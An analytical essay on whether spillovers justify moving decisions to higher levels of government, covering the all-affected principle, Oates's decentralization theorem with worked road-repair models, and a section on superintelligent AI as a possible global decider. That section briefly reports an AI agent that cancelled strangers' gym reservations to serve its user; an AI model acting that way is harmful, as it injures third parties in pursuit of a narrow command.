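# Interdependence and global decision: when do spillovers justify deciding for everyone?

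## The argument that every choice belongs to everyone

Most choices affect people who took no part in making them. Economists call these effects spillovers, or externalities. They are among the most common reasons for moving a decision from a household to a town, from a town to a state, or from a state to an international body. Taken far enough, the same reasoning seems to move every decision to humanity as a whole. Political philosophers and public economists have long asked whether it really does, and what would stop it. A newer version of the question is whether spillovers would give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any government a reason to decide for everyone, if it could.

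A town might build a bypass to get lorries out of its high street. This moves night-time traffic noise from the high street to homes beside the new route, and shops on the old road lose passing trade. The next village may get more lorries, because drivers who used to go another way now find this route quicker. House prices change in places from which the commute has become bearable. The contractor buys bitumen, which raises the price for other builders by an amount too small to detect. Any extra driving adds carbon dioxide to an atmosphere that everyone shares. The road also changes the timing of thousands of journeys, so people meet who would otherwise have missed each other, and some of them have children. After enough generations, a large part of the world's population might owe its existence, in a weak sense, to the council's vote for the bypass.

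Nothing here depends on its being a road. The general argument is short:

1. Every choice affects everyone.
2. A decision belongs to all the people whom it affects, meaning that they have a right to share in making it.
3. So every decision belongs to everyone.

Democratic theorists now call the second step the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law that all must approve what touches all similarly. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts the argument's conclusion. Fung and Gray report that he thinks everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

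This conclusion seems right for some choices. Fung and Gray begin with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but people harmed abroad have no democratic means of objecting. It is hard to see why the Texas legislature should decide the matter alone. But the numbered argument implies that even the choice about the bypass belongs to everyone.

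### Three meanings of "affects"

A choice can affect someone by leaving any causal trace in her life, by making her life go better or worse, or by wronging her, which means violating a right of hers or breaching a duty someone owes her. The last two don't always occur together. A neighbour who walks through your house while you are out, and leaves everything as it was, has wronged you without making you worse off. If a rival opens a better bakery than yours, you are worse off, but the rival probably hasn't wronged you.

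If a causal trace is enough to count as being affected, the first premise is at its most plausible. It still needs qualifying, since tomorrow's council vote cannot affect someone who dies tonight on another continent, and some disturbances may die out. Something close to it could be true, but the second premise becomes very hard to believe. A stranger whose letter arrives a minute later because of the bypass has no claim to a say in it.

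If "affects" instead means "wrongs", the second premise is strong, because people plainly have some standing to object to acts that would violate their rights. But the first premise is then false, because the bypass doesn't ordinarily wrong a herder in Mongolia, whatever else it does to him. Even when an act would wrong someone, a share in the decision may be the wrong thing to offer, since a person whose arm is about to be cut off wants a veto and would be insulted by one vote among eight billion.

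So the argument may well depend on an ambiguity. The first premise is true if the word has its causal sense, and the second is attractive if the word means injury, but no conclusion follows from premises that use the word in different senses.

The argument is easiest to defend on the middle reading, on which affecting people means changing their welfare. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, offers the best-known counterexamples to the second premise on this reading. Four men propose to a woman, and her answer matters a great deal to all four, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. The conductor Arturo Toscanini led an orchestra that could not make good money without him, yet his musicians had no right to a say in whether he retired. Someone who lends out a bus for a year may ask for it back, however much the borrowers have come to rely on it. In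 each case, Nozick says, one person has the right to decide, and other people's stake in the decision doesn't give them part of that right. He adds that the decider may still have to take those people into account.

The marriage case is persuasive under almost any political outlook. The other cases depend more on Nozick's view of property and contract, and a reader who thinks the musicians could fairly demand some notice will already disagree with him. Nozick also claims that a right to a say would cover hardly anything once we set aside decisions that others have a right to make and acts that violate rights. This claim depends on already knowing which decisions others have a right to make. In the bypass case, the council is a public body, and the next village disputes its right to send lorries towards them.

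The argument can also be defended on the welfare reading by giving people less say when they have less at stake. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a rule of this type, under which a person's voting weight on a decision rises in proportion to how far the decision affects her interests, compared with its effect on the interests of others. Each stranger would then have a minute say over the bypass, but the strangers' combined say could still be large, so the conclusion would not be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10,000 townspeople has a stake of one unit, and that each of eight billion strangers has a stake of one millionth of a unit. The town's total weight is 10,000 and the strangers' is 8,000. If each stranger's stake were doubled, the strangers would outvote the town by 16,000 to 10,000 on a road that hardly any of them would notice. The result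 therefore depends heavily on whether very small effects count at all.

Philosophers also disagree about whom a choice can affect. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that people now living can affect those who will live several generations from now, apart from close descendants. Present choices plainly have causal effects on people that far ahead, so he must mean something narrower. One familiar argument for such a view starts from the fact that the bypass changes who meets whom, and so who is born. A woman who would never have been born without the road is not better or worse off because of it, since she would not otherwise have existed. On that reasoning, the choices with the most distant effects do not affect the people living then in the sense that matters for a vote. Readers who think that a ruined climate harms the people who inherit it will want a different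 account of harm.

John Stuart Mill considered the first premise in *On Liberty* (1859), where an objector argues that "No person is an entirely isolated being". The objector says that a man who wastes his property harms those it supported, one who ruins his health becomes a burden on others, and even one who does no direct harm sets a bad example. Mill grants nearly all of this but replies that society's right to intervene depends on the kind of effect. Society may step in when conduct breaches "a distinct and assignable obligation", or causes definite damage or a definite risk of it. It should put up with the inconvenience for the sake of freedom when the injury is only "constructive", meaning that the conduct breaks no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person except the man himself. So nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman may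 be punished for being drunk on duty. A spendthrift who cannot pay his creditors is responsible for the unpaid debt, and would be equally responsible if he had put their money into a prudent investment.

Mill's test falls somewhere between counting any loss of welfare and counting only wrongs, since definite damage can be enough even if nobody has broken a promise or stolen anything. It works well enough for most of the bypass's effects, counting the village's lorries but not the price of bitumen. Carbon dioxide is harder to classify because the damage is real, yet nobody can say which person this road has hurt. A test that requires an identifiable victim could excuse every contributor to a serious harm. Mill does allow for damage "to the public", which may solve this problem, but then one needs to know how small a contribution to public damage can be and still count.

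### Who decides, and what follows

A local unit is any decision-maker smaller than the whole, such as a person, a town, a region or a state. The centre is the body that decides for all the local units together. The spillover test assigns a decision to the smallest unit that contains its significant effects. If the bypass matters only to the town and the village, the test assigns the decision to a body that covers both, perhaps the county, and no higher. The test depends on the word "significant", because without it any causal trace would count and the smallest unit that contains the effects would always be humanity.

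Subsidiarity, a related principle, holds that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot do the task adequately. If the town and the village can settle the matter of the lorries by agreement, the county has no reason to step in under subsidiarity, whereas a strict spillover test would give the decision to the county as soon as a lorry crossed the boundary.

The two principles differ because a spillover raises three questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others: whom the choice affects, who should decide, and what remedy, if any, the effect justifies. The first is mostly a matter of fact, once the meaning of "affects" is settled. The village can have a strong complaint about lorries without having a right to vote in the town. It might have a right to speak at the council's hearing, to receive compensation, or to obtain a court order against traffic at night. Fung and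 Gray also count some weaker measures of this kind as forms of influence, including a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people's interests.

Mill says that once conduct harms the interests of others, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interference would do any good becomes "open to discussion". Society may still decide to leave the conduct alone. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin distinguishes who gets a vote from what they get to vote on. He argues that in an ideal world democracy would have no limit on who votes but should still have some limits on what they vote on. One could therefore accept that everybody has a share in collective decisions and deny that the town's bypass, or a woman's choice of husband, is a collective decision.

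### Why a superintelligence raises the stakes

At present the argument rarely matters in practice for something like the bitumen on one road, because no government can trace an effect that small and no world body could hear eight billion people about it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, might remove both obstacles. It could trace effects much further than any planning inquiry does and enforce a decision everywhere at once. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call such a system a speculative prospect, and it remains one. Imagining one still helps test the argument, because it helps distinguish limits on central decision that rest on principle from those that rest only on the centre's ignorance or weakness.

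Some of Mill's own defences are of the weaker kind. *On Liberty* argues that the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly. A machine that knew people better than they know themselves would weaken both arguments. The case of the woman with four suitors is stronger, because her right to choose doesn't depend on anyone being bad at predicting which marriage would turn out best.

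How worrying this is depends on how the machine takes direction. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes several types of system, including genies and sovereigns. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. The summary adds that the line between them is fine. A sufficiently broad command leaves a genie with almost as much to decide as a sovereign has. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, therefore restricts a genie to orders of limited scope, which it can complete with bounded effort and can check with its user along the way. The entry also warns that whoever commands a genie faces continual temptation.

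A local unit such as the town could own a genie, and the village would then have to live with what the town asked for. Something similar already happens on a small scale with ordinary AI agents. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares these agents to the genies of old stories and describes one that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user's command was entirely local, but carrying it out harmed strangers. A sovereign in charge of the whole world raises the opposite worry, since it would take the place of the centre and the numbered argument would give it every decision.

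Most people who imagine such a sovereign want it to defer to what humanity collectively chooses. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that the machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes would then agree. His simplest illustration is a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's scheme applies the same idea, in a much more elaborate form, to the future of humanity. A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align a machine with such a complicated target.

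Yudkowsky thought that humanity's extrapolated wishes should settle on a small set of universal background rules and "not optimize every detail of individual lives". But he treated this as a guess about what people would turn out to want, and deliberately kept it out of the machine's initial design, so any restraint would have to come from the extrapolated wishes themselves. A machine that deferred to humanity and also accepted the numbered argument would have no reason of its own to leave the bypass to the town.

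There are four main replies to the argument. The first is to accept the second premise and give everyone the bypass affects a part in the decision, wherever they live. The second, which economists associate with Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem, is to weigh the spillovers against the loss from overriding differences between places. The county would then decide on the road only if the effect of the lorries on the village mattered more than what the county would get wrong about the town. The third, held by those who side with Mill or Nozick, is to exclude some effects before weighing any. The fourth is to let the village and the town bargain. The village can pay the town to move the route, or the town can pay the village to put up with the noise, and no one else needs to be involved in the decision.

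## Oates's decentralization theorem and the spillover test

Fiscal federalism is the branch of public economics that studies which level of government should provide a service and which should raise the money for it. Economists in this field accept that most local choices affect other places, and that a town that ignores those effects will often choose badly. They argue that this doesn't settle who should decide, because a higher level of government can misjudge the town's own needs. They propose comparing the harm done by the two mistakes.

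Someone who gives this reply can accept much of the numbered argument, including that the bypass affects a herder in Mongolia and that his interests matter as much as anyone's, without adopting Nozick's view of rights. The claim is only that the herder loses almost nothing when the town ignores him, while towns would lose a good deal if a world body planned their roads. In its strongest form, the position is that a central decision is justified only if it does better overall, and that a spillover alone can't show that it does.

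### The theorem and its proof

Wallace Oates gave the position its central result, the decentralization theorem, in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It can be illustrated with a country of several towns, each of which needs some amount of a public good such as street lighting. Oates made three assumptions. There are no spillovers, so lighting in one town does nothing for people elsewhere. A given amount of lighting in a given town costs the same whether the town or the central government supplies it. The central government supplies every town with the same amount (uniform provision). Under these assumptions, if each town supplies the amount that is best for its own residents, the towns together do at least as well as they would under any uniform amount.

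The proof takes a few lines. Write B_i(g) for what an amount g of lighting is worth to the people of town i, and C_i(g) for what it costs there. Town i chooses the amount g_i* that makes B_i(g) − C_i(g) as large as possible. Now let the centre choose any uniform amount u. The town could have chosen u for itself, so

B_i(g_i*) − C_i(g_i*) ≥ B_i(u) − C_i(u).

The same holds in every town, so the total across towns under local choice is at least as large as the total under u. The totals are equal only if u is a best amount for every town.

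If lighting spilled over, the inequality would leave out the effects of a town's choice on its neighbours. If the centre could buy lamps more cheaply in bulk, the cost on the right would be lower than the cost on the left, and uniform provision might be better. In *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016) make the same two exceptions when they restate Oates's result. They say that without spillovers or economies of scale, local provision weakly dominates central provision, which means that it is never worse.

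The proof also assumes that each town's government knows what its residents want and supplies it. A corrupt council, or one controlled by a few landowners, might easily do worse than a uniform national standard. So the theorem compares local governments at their best with a centre that can only set the same policy everywhere.

Lockwood (2002), in *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, quotes Oates as saying that the gain from local provision grows with the diversity of demands across the country. This is a claim about what would be best, and governments don't obviously act on it. Lockwood cites 1988 work by Wallis and Oates that found no strong evidence that linguistic and ethnic diversity leads countries to decentralize their finances. The theorem supports the rule in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that local governments should supply goods whose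 consumption stays within their borders and the central government should supply national ones.

### Drawing boundaries by who benefits

Many goods fit neither description, because their benefits cross a border without reaching the whole nation. An obvious remedy is to move the border. Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, gave this idea one of its usual names. As *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* defines the principle, the government that runs and pays for a policy should cover exactly the area where people benefit from it. A government that covers too small an area has no reason to consider the outsiders who gain or lose, while one that covers too large an area makes some people pay for a service that does nothing for them.

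Fiscal equivalence is close to the spillover test, and it doesn't obviously favour large governments. Services differ in how far they reach. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, concluded that the principle would call for different but overlapping jurisdictions. One household might belong to a street-level jurisdiction for lighting, a river-basin jurisdiction for sewage and a continental jurisdiction for air-traffic control.

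But fiscal equivalence supports small governments only if the benefits of services are geographically limited. Unlike the spillover test, it doesn't require effects to be "significant". If every service affects everyone's welfare even slightly, all of Musgrave's overlapping jurisdictions have the same boundary and merge into one world government that provides everything.

A jurisdiction this wide can also fail the people who care most. Olson later used the word "internality" for a related problem, which Lockwood describes, in which a local good is worth far more than it costs but can still fail to win a national majority because more people pay for it than benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mending a road costs 100. The repair is worth 150 to the 100 residents of a town and 1 in total to 9,900 people elsewhere. Since everyone benefits a little, strict fiscal equivalence puts all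 10,000 people in one jurisdiction. If they split the cost equally, each pays 0.01, while each outsider gains about 0.0001. The 9,900 outsiders therefore have reason to vote against the repair, even though it is worth about 1.5 times its cost. Charging people in proportion to their benefit would solve the problem, but someone would first have to measure 9,900 tiny benefits.

A usable test therefore needs a threshold for how large a spillover must be to justify deciding centrally. For fiscal federalists, a spillover is large enough when local governments' neglect of it would do more harm than a uniform central policy. A small model illustrates this comparison.

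### A town, a village and a spillover

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, compare local and central provision in a model with two districts. Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, a set of lecture slides on their article, sets out the formulas. Call the districts the town and the village, and let the good be road repair, since residents of each also drive on the other's roads. The districts have equal populations, and a unit of repair costs 1. If district i gets an amount g_i and the other district gets g_j, the people of district i value the two amounts at

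m_i [(1 − κ) ln g_i + κ ln g_j].

Here m_i measures how much people in district i care about roads, and κ (kappa) measures the spillover. When κ is 0, people care only about their own district's roads, and when it is 1/2, they care equally about both districts' roads. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of repair worth less than the one before.

Under local choice, the town controls only its own roads. Another unit of repair is worth m_1(1 − κ)/g_1 to the town and costs 1, so the town stops at g_1 = m_1(1 − κ). The village chooses its repairs the same way. Neither counts the benefit to the other place's drivers, so both repair too little.

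A centre that must provide the same amount in both districts does best by choosing (m_1 + m_2)/2. This amount does not depend on the spillover κ, because when all roads are equally good it makes no difference whose roads people use.

The ideal amount for district i counts what its roads are worth to everyone, and is m_i(1 − κ) + m_jκ.

Suppose that the town cares three times as much about roads as the village, with m_1 = 3 and m_2 = 1, and that κ = 0.1. Under local choice the town gets 2.7 and the village 0.9. Uniform provision gives each 2. The ideal is 2.8 for the town and 1.2 for the village. The table gives the total surplus, which is the value of the roads to both districts minus the cost of repairing them. The figures are negative only because of the units, and only the differences between them matter.

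| Spillover κ | Local choice | Uniform provision | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.704 | −1.227 | −0.704 |
| 0.1 | −0.945 | −1.227 | −0.898 |
| 0.2 | −1.236 | −1.227 | −1.045 |
| 0.3 | −1.590 | −1.227 | −1.147 |
| 0.5 | −2.575 | −1.227 | −1.227 |

At κ = 0.1, local choice falls short of the ideal by 0.047 and uniform provision by 0.329, seven times as much. Local choice remains better until κ reaches about 0.197, when roughly a fifth of the weight people put on roads falls on the other district's. So a spillover does not by itself justify uniform central provision, even if everyone agrees that it is real and that the town and the village both ignore it.

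The value of κ above which central provision is better depends on how much the districts differ. If both had m = 2, uniform provision would be exactly right, and central provision would be better at any κ above zero. With values of 2.5 and 1.5, the threshold is about 0.15. Values of 3.5 and 0.5 raise it only to about 0.20. The larger difference makes uniform provision a worse fit, but it also makes local neglect worse, because a village that barely cares about roads neglects ones that matter a great deal to the town.

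The choice usually includes levels of government between one town and everybody. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* adds regional governments to a model in this tradition, which considerably shrinks the central government's role in providing local public goods. For the bypass, this suggests comparing the town with the county before considering the state or the world. The comparison also assumes that the town and the village can't make their own deal. Lockwood says nearly all the literature on decentralization makes this assumption.

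### A centre that can treat places differently

In the table, the case for local choice depends on the centre having to give both districts the same amount. A centre that could supply 2.8 to the town and 1.2 to the village would reach the ideal. It would tie with local choice at κ = 0 and beat it at every higher value, by 0.047 at κ = 0.1, by 0.192 at κ = 0.2 and by 1.348 at κ = 0.5.

This result doesn't depend on logarithms or on having only two districts. A central government that knows what each place wants, and is free to treat places differently, can always copy what they would have chosen. It therefore can't do worse than local choice, and it can do better wherever local choice leaves a spillover uncorrected. Lockwood raises this as a challenge to models in which governments maximize welfare, since a central government that can bind itself in advance "can always replicate the decentralized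 outcome". Besley and Coate similarly conclude, in an earlier version of their paper, that the disadvantages of centralization stressed in the older literature disappear when governments are benevolent.

Oates assumed uniformity partly as a matter of definition. In *Fiscal Federalism* he reasoned that a centre which reproduced the varied outputs of local governments would be economically equivalent to a federal system with a decision-making unit for each jurisdiction, so he kept the word "centralized" for uniform provision. On this usage, a superintelligence that set the lighting of every town separately would count as equivalent to a federal system, even though no town decided anything. The theorem therefore shows that varied provision beats uniform provision when tastes vary, but it doesn't show who should decide what each place gets. Oates later acknowledged in his survey of the field,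 *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999), that with perfect information a benevolent planner could prescribe the right amount for each place.

The assumption of uniformity seems only partly true of real central governments. Lockwood points out that their spending is typically not uniform per head. The formulas for federal block grants in the United States, for example, take account of income per head and how heavily a state taxes itself, among other things. But Lockwood also observes that national tax codes are almost always the same across a country. A minister might also find it hard to explain why one town gets twice as much street lighting as another simply because its people like light more. These pressures toward uniformity come from what voters will tolerate and what officials can find out, not from the idea of central decision itself.

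So the theorem doesn't justify local choice over decisions by a well-informed, benevolent centre. If the numbered argument is right that every choice affects everyone's welfare, then κ is above zero for every decision, and such a centre would always do better than local choice.

In the example, when κ is small, the ideal beats local choice by only about 4.7 times the square of κ. A spillover of 0.01 makes the advantage about 0.0005, and a spillover of one in a million makes it about five trillionths. In general, a town that provides very nearly the right amount loses almost nothing from the error, so correcting it gains almost nothing. If a central decision brings any fixed loss, whether from delay, administration or occasional blunders, that loss will outweigh the gain once the spillover is small enough. The word "significant" in the spillover test therefore has some content even when the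 centre can tailor provision.

This is limited comfort, though, because the total benefit or harm to outsiders has to be small, and billions of tiny stakes can add up, as they did in the weighted vote on the bypass. The squared rule therefore removes the case for centralizing decisions about the stranger's late letter, but may not remove it for carbon dioxide.

### Costs that come from politics

Economists who dropped the assumption of uniformity had to find another source for the drawbacks of central decisions, and they looked mainly at how central bodies reach them. Oates (2005), in *Toward A Second-Generation Theory of Fiscal Federalism*, surveys this newer work and calls it "second-generation theory" to distinguish it from the tradition his own book helped start.

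In Besley and Coate's version, each district elects a representative to a central legislature, which can set a different amount of the good for each district and pays for it all with a common tax. According to Besley and Coate, sharing the cost creates a conflict between the districts. With no spillover, the town's residents want a lot of repair on their own roads and none on the village's, because they pay half the cost of both.

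The outcome depends on how the legislature behaves. Suppose it works by minimum winning coalitions, meaning that the smallest group able to pass a bill takes control and looks after its own districts. With two districts, each representative has an even chance of being in control. In the earlier example with κ = 0.1, the town gets 5.4 and the village 0.6 if the town's representative is in control. If the village's representative is in control, the village gets 1.8 and the town 0.2. The average surplus is −3.846, much worse than under local choice (−0.945) or uniform provision. Local choice now does better than the centre until κ reaches about 0.379, almost twice the earlier threshold. Even when the two districts are identical, the legislature does better than local choice only if κ is above about 0.32, whereas a centre held to uniformity would do better with any spillover at all.

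These figures may overstate the harm. Over the two outcomes, the town gets 2.8 on average and the village gets 1.2, which are exactly the ideal amounts, so the whole loss comes from the variation between outcomes. Simpson asks in his slides whether the average might be the better measure, at least for someone interested in the long run. The answer probably depends on the good. A town that repairs its roads thoroughly one year can benefit for a while afterward, but it can't save extra policing for later.

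A more cooperative legislature removes the swings but creates a different problem. If the representatives always choose what is best for the two of them jointly, voters gain by electing someone who wants more roads than they do, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose κ = 0. The town's voters pay only half the cost of their own roads, so they want 6 units, twice the efficient amount, and can get them by electing a representative with m = 6. The village's voters elect someone with m = 2 and get 2 units. Each district overspends at the other's expense, and the total surplus is −1.932, compared with −0.704 under local choice.

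Between similar districts, larger spillovers weaken this temptation, because an enthusiastic representative also increases what the neighbours get and so raises the shared bill. Two identical districts would do better under the cooperative legislature once κ passed about 0.24. If the districts differ, though, large spillovers create a new distortion. At κ = 1/2, the town still elects a representative with m = 6, and the village responds by electing someone who sees no value in roads. Each district ends up with 3 units, which is what the town wants but 1.5 times the ideal amount.

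Lockwood studies legislatures with more members. His model has an odd number of regions, each with one project, such as an airport or a university, that the legislature can fund or refuse. Every region pays a fixed share of the cost of whatever passes, so it judges another region's project by the net spillover, which is the benefit or harm it receives from the project minus its share of the cost. Delegates propose bundles of projects and vote on them in turn, and the last vote is always between the surviving bundle and funding nothing.

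Lockwood assumes, among other things, that all regions agree on which projects have positive net spillovers. If any projects do, the legislature funds only those. If none do, it funds a bare majority of the projects, choosing those that burden the other regions least. When projects have no spillovers at all, these are the cheapest ones. Under Lockwood's assumptions, a project's benefit to its own region does not affect whether it passes.

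Suppose that three towns each have a project. The projects cost 6, 9 and 12, and are worth 8, 8 and 40 to their own towns and nothing to anyone else. Left alone, the first and third towns build, for a total gain of 30. The second doesn't, because its project costs more than it is worth. A legislature that splits costs equally funds the two cheapest projects, for a total gain of 1. It would pass over the third project even if that project were worth 400.

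The two towns whose projects pass each do better under the legislature than they did alone, so a majority would vote to set it up, even though it wipes out nearly all of the total gain. Lockwood finds more generally that, without spillovers, local choice can never be better for every region, because some region with a costly project will always gain from sharing its bill. Anyone who defends local choice on these grounds therefore has to appeal to the total gain and can't promise that nobody would lose.

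Much of Oates's conclusion still holds in Lockwood's model, which drops the assumption of uniformity. Local choice is at least as efficient as the legislature when there are no spillovers, and the reverse is true when spillovers are positive and large enough. But Lockwood finds no such general result for large harmful spillovers, which are the ones that matter to a village facing more lorries. The case for the centre also doesn't always strengthen as spillovers grow. When a spillover becomes just large enough for every region to want the cheapest project, the number of projects that the legislature funds can drop from a bare majority to one. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* describes another exception, in which a larger spillover narrows the gap between central and local choice if local choice leads to higher public spending.

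Second-generation work also identifies a problem with centralization that has little to do with dividing up projects. Hatfield and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *A Political Economy Theory of Partial Decentralization*, consider voters who use taxes on capital to redistribute wealth. If investors expect high taxes, they invest less, which leaves less to redistribute. The median voter would like to promise lower taxes, but the promise isn't credible under a central government. Giving some functions to local governments helps because they compete for investment and so avoid taxing it heavily. In this model, the median voter wants only partial decentralization, since full decentralization would give up too much redistribution.

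### Which of these costs need a human legislature?

The swings between winning coalitions occur only when representatives look after their own districts and a majority can impose its choice. Lockwood's result, in which the most valuable project fails, depends on much the same conditions. A superintelligence would avoid both problems if it worked out the best amount for each district and supplied it, but both would remain if it merely carried out the resolutions of a world parliament. The parliament would still be choosing the projects, so better execution would not help the town whose project is worth 40.

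Strategic delegation is harder to escape, because the same problem can arise without elections. Suppose a benevolent centre has no legislature and asks each district how much it cares about roads, then supplies what would be ideal if the answers were true and splits the bill equally. With no spillover, the town does best by answering 6 when the truth is 3. The algebra is the same as in the cooperative legislature, with an exaggerated answer in place of an enthusiastic representative. The problem arises whenever the centre relies on what people tell it and somebody else pays part of the cost.

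A machine could avoid the problem by making each district pay the full cost of what it asks for, or by finding out what people want without asking them. The second option fits badly with a superintelligence that defers to people's collective choices. If the town votes for 6 and the machine supplies 3 because it has concluded that the town is exaggerating, the machine may be right about the roads, but it is no longer deferring in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky's proposal would avoid the exaggeration in principle, since it doesn't take people's requests at face value, but it leaves the machine to work out what they would really want.

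The problem of credible promises can also arise without a legislature. Investors who fear next year's taxes have the same reason to hold back whether a parliament or a machine sets them, as long as the taxes can be changed. A machine could make believable promises if its policies were permanently fixed, but not if it followed the current wishes of a majority, since those might change by next year. The remedy in Hatfield and Padró i Miquel's model also depends on governments competing for investment, and a single centre governing the whole world would have no competitors.

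## The case for giving everyone affected a say

Fiscal federalists ask which level of government would decide best. Many democratic theorists think this leaves something out, because people who have to live with a decision may have a right to share in making it, even if someone else would decide well for them. If the county routed the lorries exactly as the village wanted but never asked, the villagers would lose nothing measured in the last section's table, but they might still resent having had no say.

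The all-affected principle gets its appeal from this idea of self-government. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* bases the principle on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination, which other people's choices can affect. The paper adds that the principle is not a theory of political organization. So one can think the villagers deserve to be included without knowing which body should include them.

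### How Goodin reaches a world electorate

Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nearly everyone should vote on nearly everything. Most of the steps in his argument look reasonable on their own, though the conclusion sounds like something an opponent would use to refute the principle that everyone affected should have a say.

He begins with the puzzle of how a democracy's electorate is first chosen. People can't decide this by voting, because they would first have to know who may take part in that vote. One response is that democratic theory doesn't settle the question and any group can serve as the electorate. Most theorists reject this because it would let Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, count as a democracy.

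Actual electorates mostly follow nationality, and Goodin sees some sense in this because people who share a territory and a history tend to affect one another's lives. But nationality is only a rough guide to who affects whom, so he would base the electorate on the effects directly.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone whom the law binds. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, says that this principle has the closer historical tie to the widening of the franchise. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges relied on it when she argued that women, who could be sent to the scaffold, should also be able to enter the legislature. Goodin objects that laws affect people they don't bind. A national fishing quota binds only that country's boats, but it affects foreign fishermen too. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising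 all subjected*, reconstruct the rival principle sympathetically and still find fault with its best version. The all-subjected principle does have the advantage here of creating no pressure to set up a world government, though it would give everyone a vote under one if it existed.

Goodin thinks it is incoherent to give a say only to the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on how the vote goes. Suppose the bypass could run past an eastern hamlet or a western one, and only the hamlet that gets the road counts as affected. If the eastern hamlet alone votes, it sends the road west, which means the western hamlet should have voted instead. The same problem arises in reverse if the western hamlet alone votes. Lagerspetz discusses a two-option case of this kind and finds it natural to include both groups. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options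 might affect, compared with leaving things as they are.

So far the argument supports giving two hamlets a vote. It extends to the whole world because choosing which options to consider is also a decision. Instead of considering these two routes, the council could have spent the money on a school, or on a clinic in Mongolia. Lagerspetz points out that any dollar or hour that goes to one use could have gone to another, so everyone has a possible interest in what gets proposed. Goodin accepts this result, and thinks that ideally almost every person on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

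The agenda step seems to me the weakest, since a reader can accept everything before it without accepting it. It assumes that people are affected by anyone who could have given them a benefit but didn't. Few people would say that the council has affected a herder by not building him a clinic, and anyone who agrees with Nozick will add that the money was the town's to spend. But a reader who thinks that rich places owe a great deal to poor ones may find the step natural.

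*Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) disputes an earlier step in the argument. It defends the "actually affected" version against the charge of incoherence, then asks how to specify the options. If the council fixes the two routes before anyone votes, the choice between them actually affects both hamlets, since one gets the road and the other escapes it. This removes the paradox without enfranchising the world. Somebody still has to fix the options, and Goodin could say that this decision belongs to everyone. Even then, everyone could exercise that right once, by agreeing on a general rule that leaves local roads to local people.

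### Does it hurt to include too many people?

Goodin argues that letting outsiders vote would not cause them to outvote the people with most at stake. Lagerspetz illustrates the argument with a decision that matters to 1,000 people, in which a million others also vote. Goodin expects the million to vote at random because they have no interests at stake. About half a million would vote each way, their votes would cancel out, and the 1,000 would decide the outcome.

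The random votes cancel only approximately, though. If a million people vote by tossing coins, the typical gap between the two sides is around 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. If the 1,000 affected people split 600 to 400, their majority wins only about 58% of the time. If they are unanimous, they win about 84% of the time. With eight billion coin-tossers, even a unanimous 1,000 would win only about 50.4% of the time.

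Lagerspetz notes that people with nothing at stake would abstain, which would save Goodin's result. But he objects that actual voters are less neutral, because they vote on prejudices, mistaken ideas of their interests, and nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live their own lives. Even a slight bias can decide the vote. If the million split 50.1% to 49.9% against what the 1,000 want, their majority of 2,000 defeats the 1,000 even if the 1,000 are unanimous. Lagerspetz also points out that if including too many people were harmless, demands for regional autonomy inside a democracy would be pointless, because a small region would lose nothing by letting the whole country vote on its affairs.

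Goodin concedes that a world electorate is impractical and asks what would best approximate it. Lagerspetz also objects that the nation, though larger than the town, may not come closer, because whatever makes a decision unsuitable for the whole world may also make it unsuitable for the nation. So even someone who agrees that everyone should ideally vote on the bypass has no reason yet to take the decision away from the council.

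### Held's tests

David Held's version of the principle is much less sweeping. He argued for cosmopolitan democracy, meaning democratic institutions above the state as well as within it. He reasoned that other countries' decisions increasingly affect people's lives, so a vote at home no longer gives them much control over their circumstances.

In a 1995 passage that Tännsjö quotes, Held proposes three tests for the level at which a decision should be made. "Extensiveness" concerns which peoples a problem significantly affects, within and across borders. "Intensity" concerns how severely it affects them, and so how far national, regional or global legislation is justified. "Comparative efficiency" is a form of subsidiarity.

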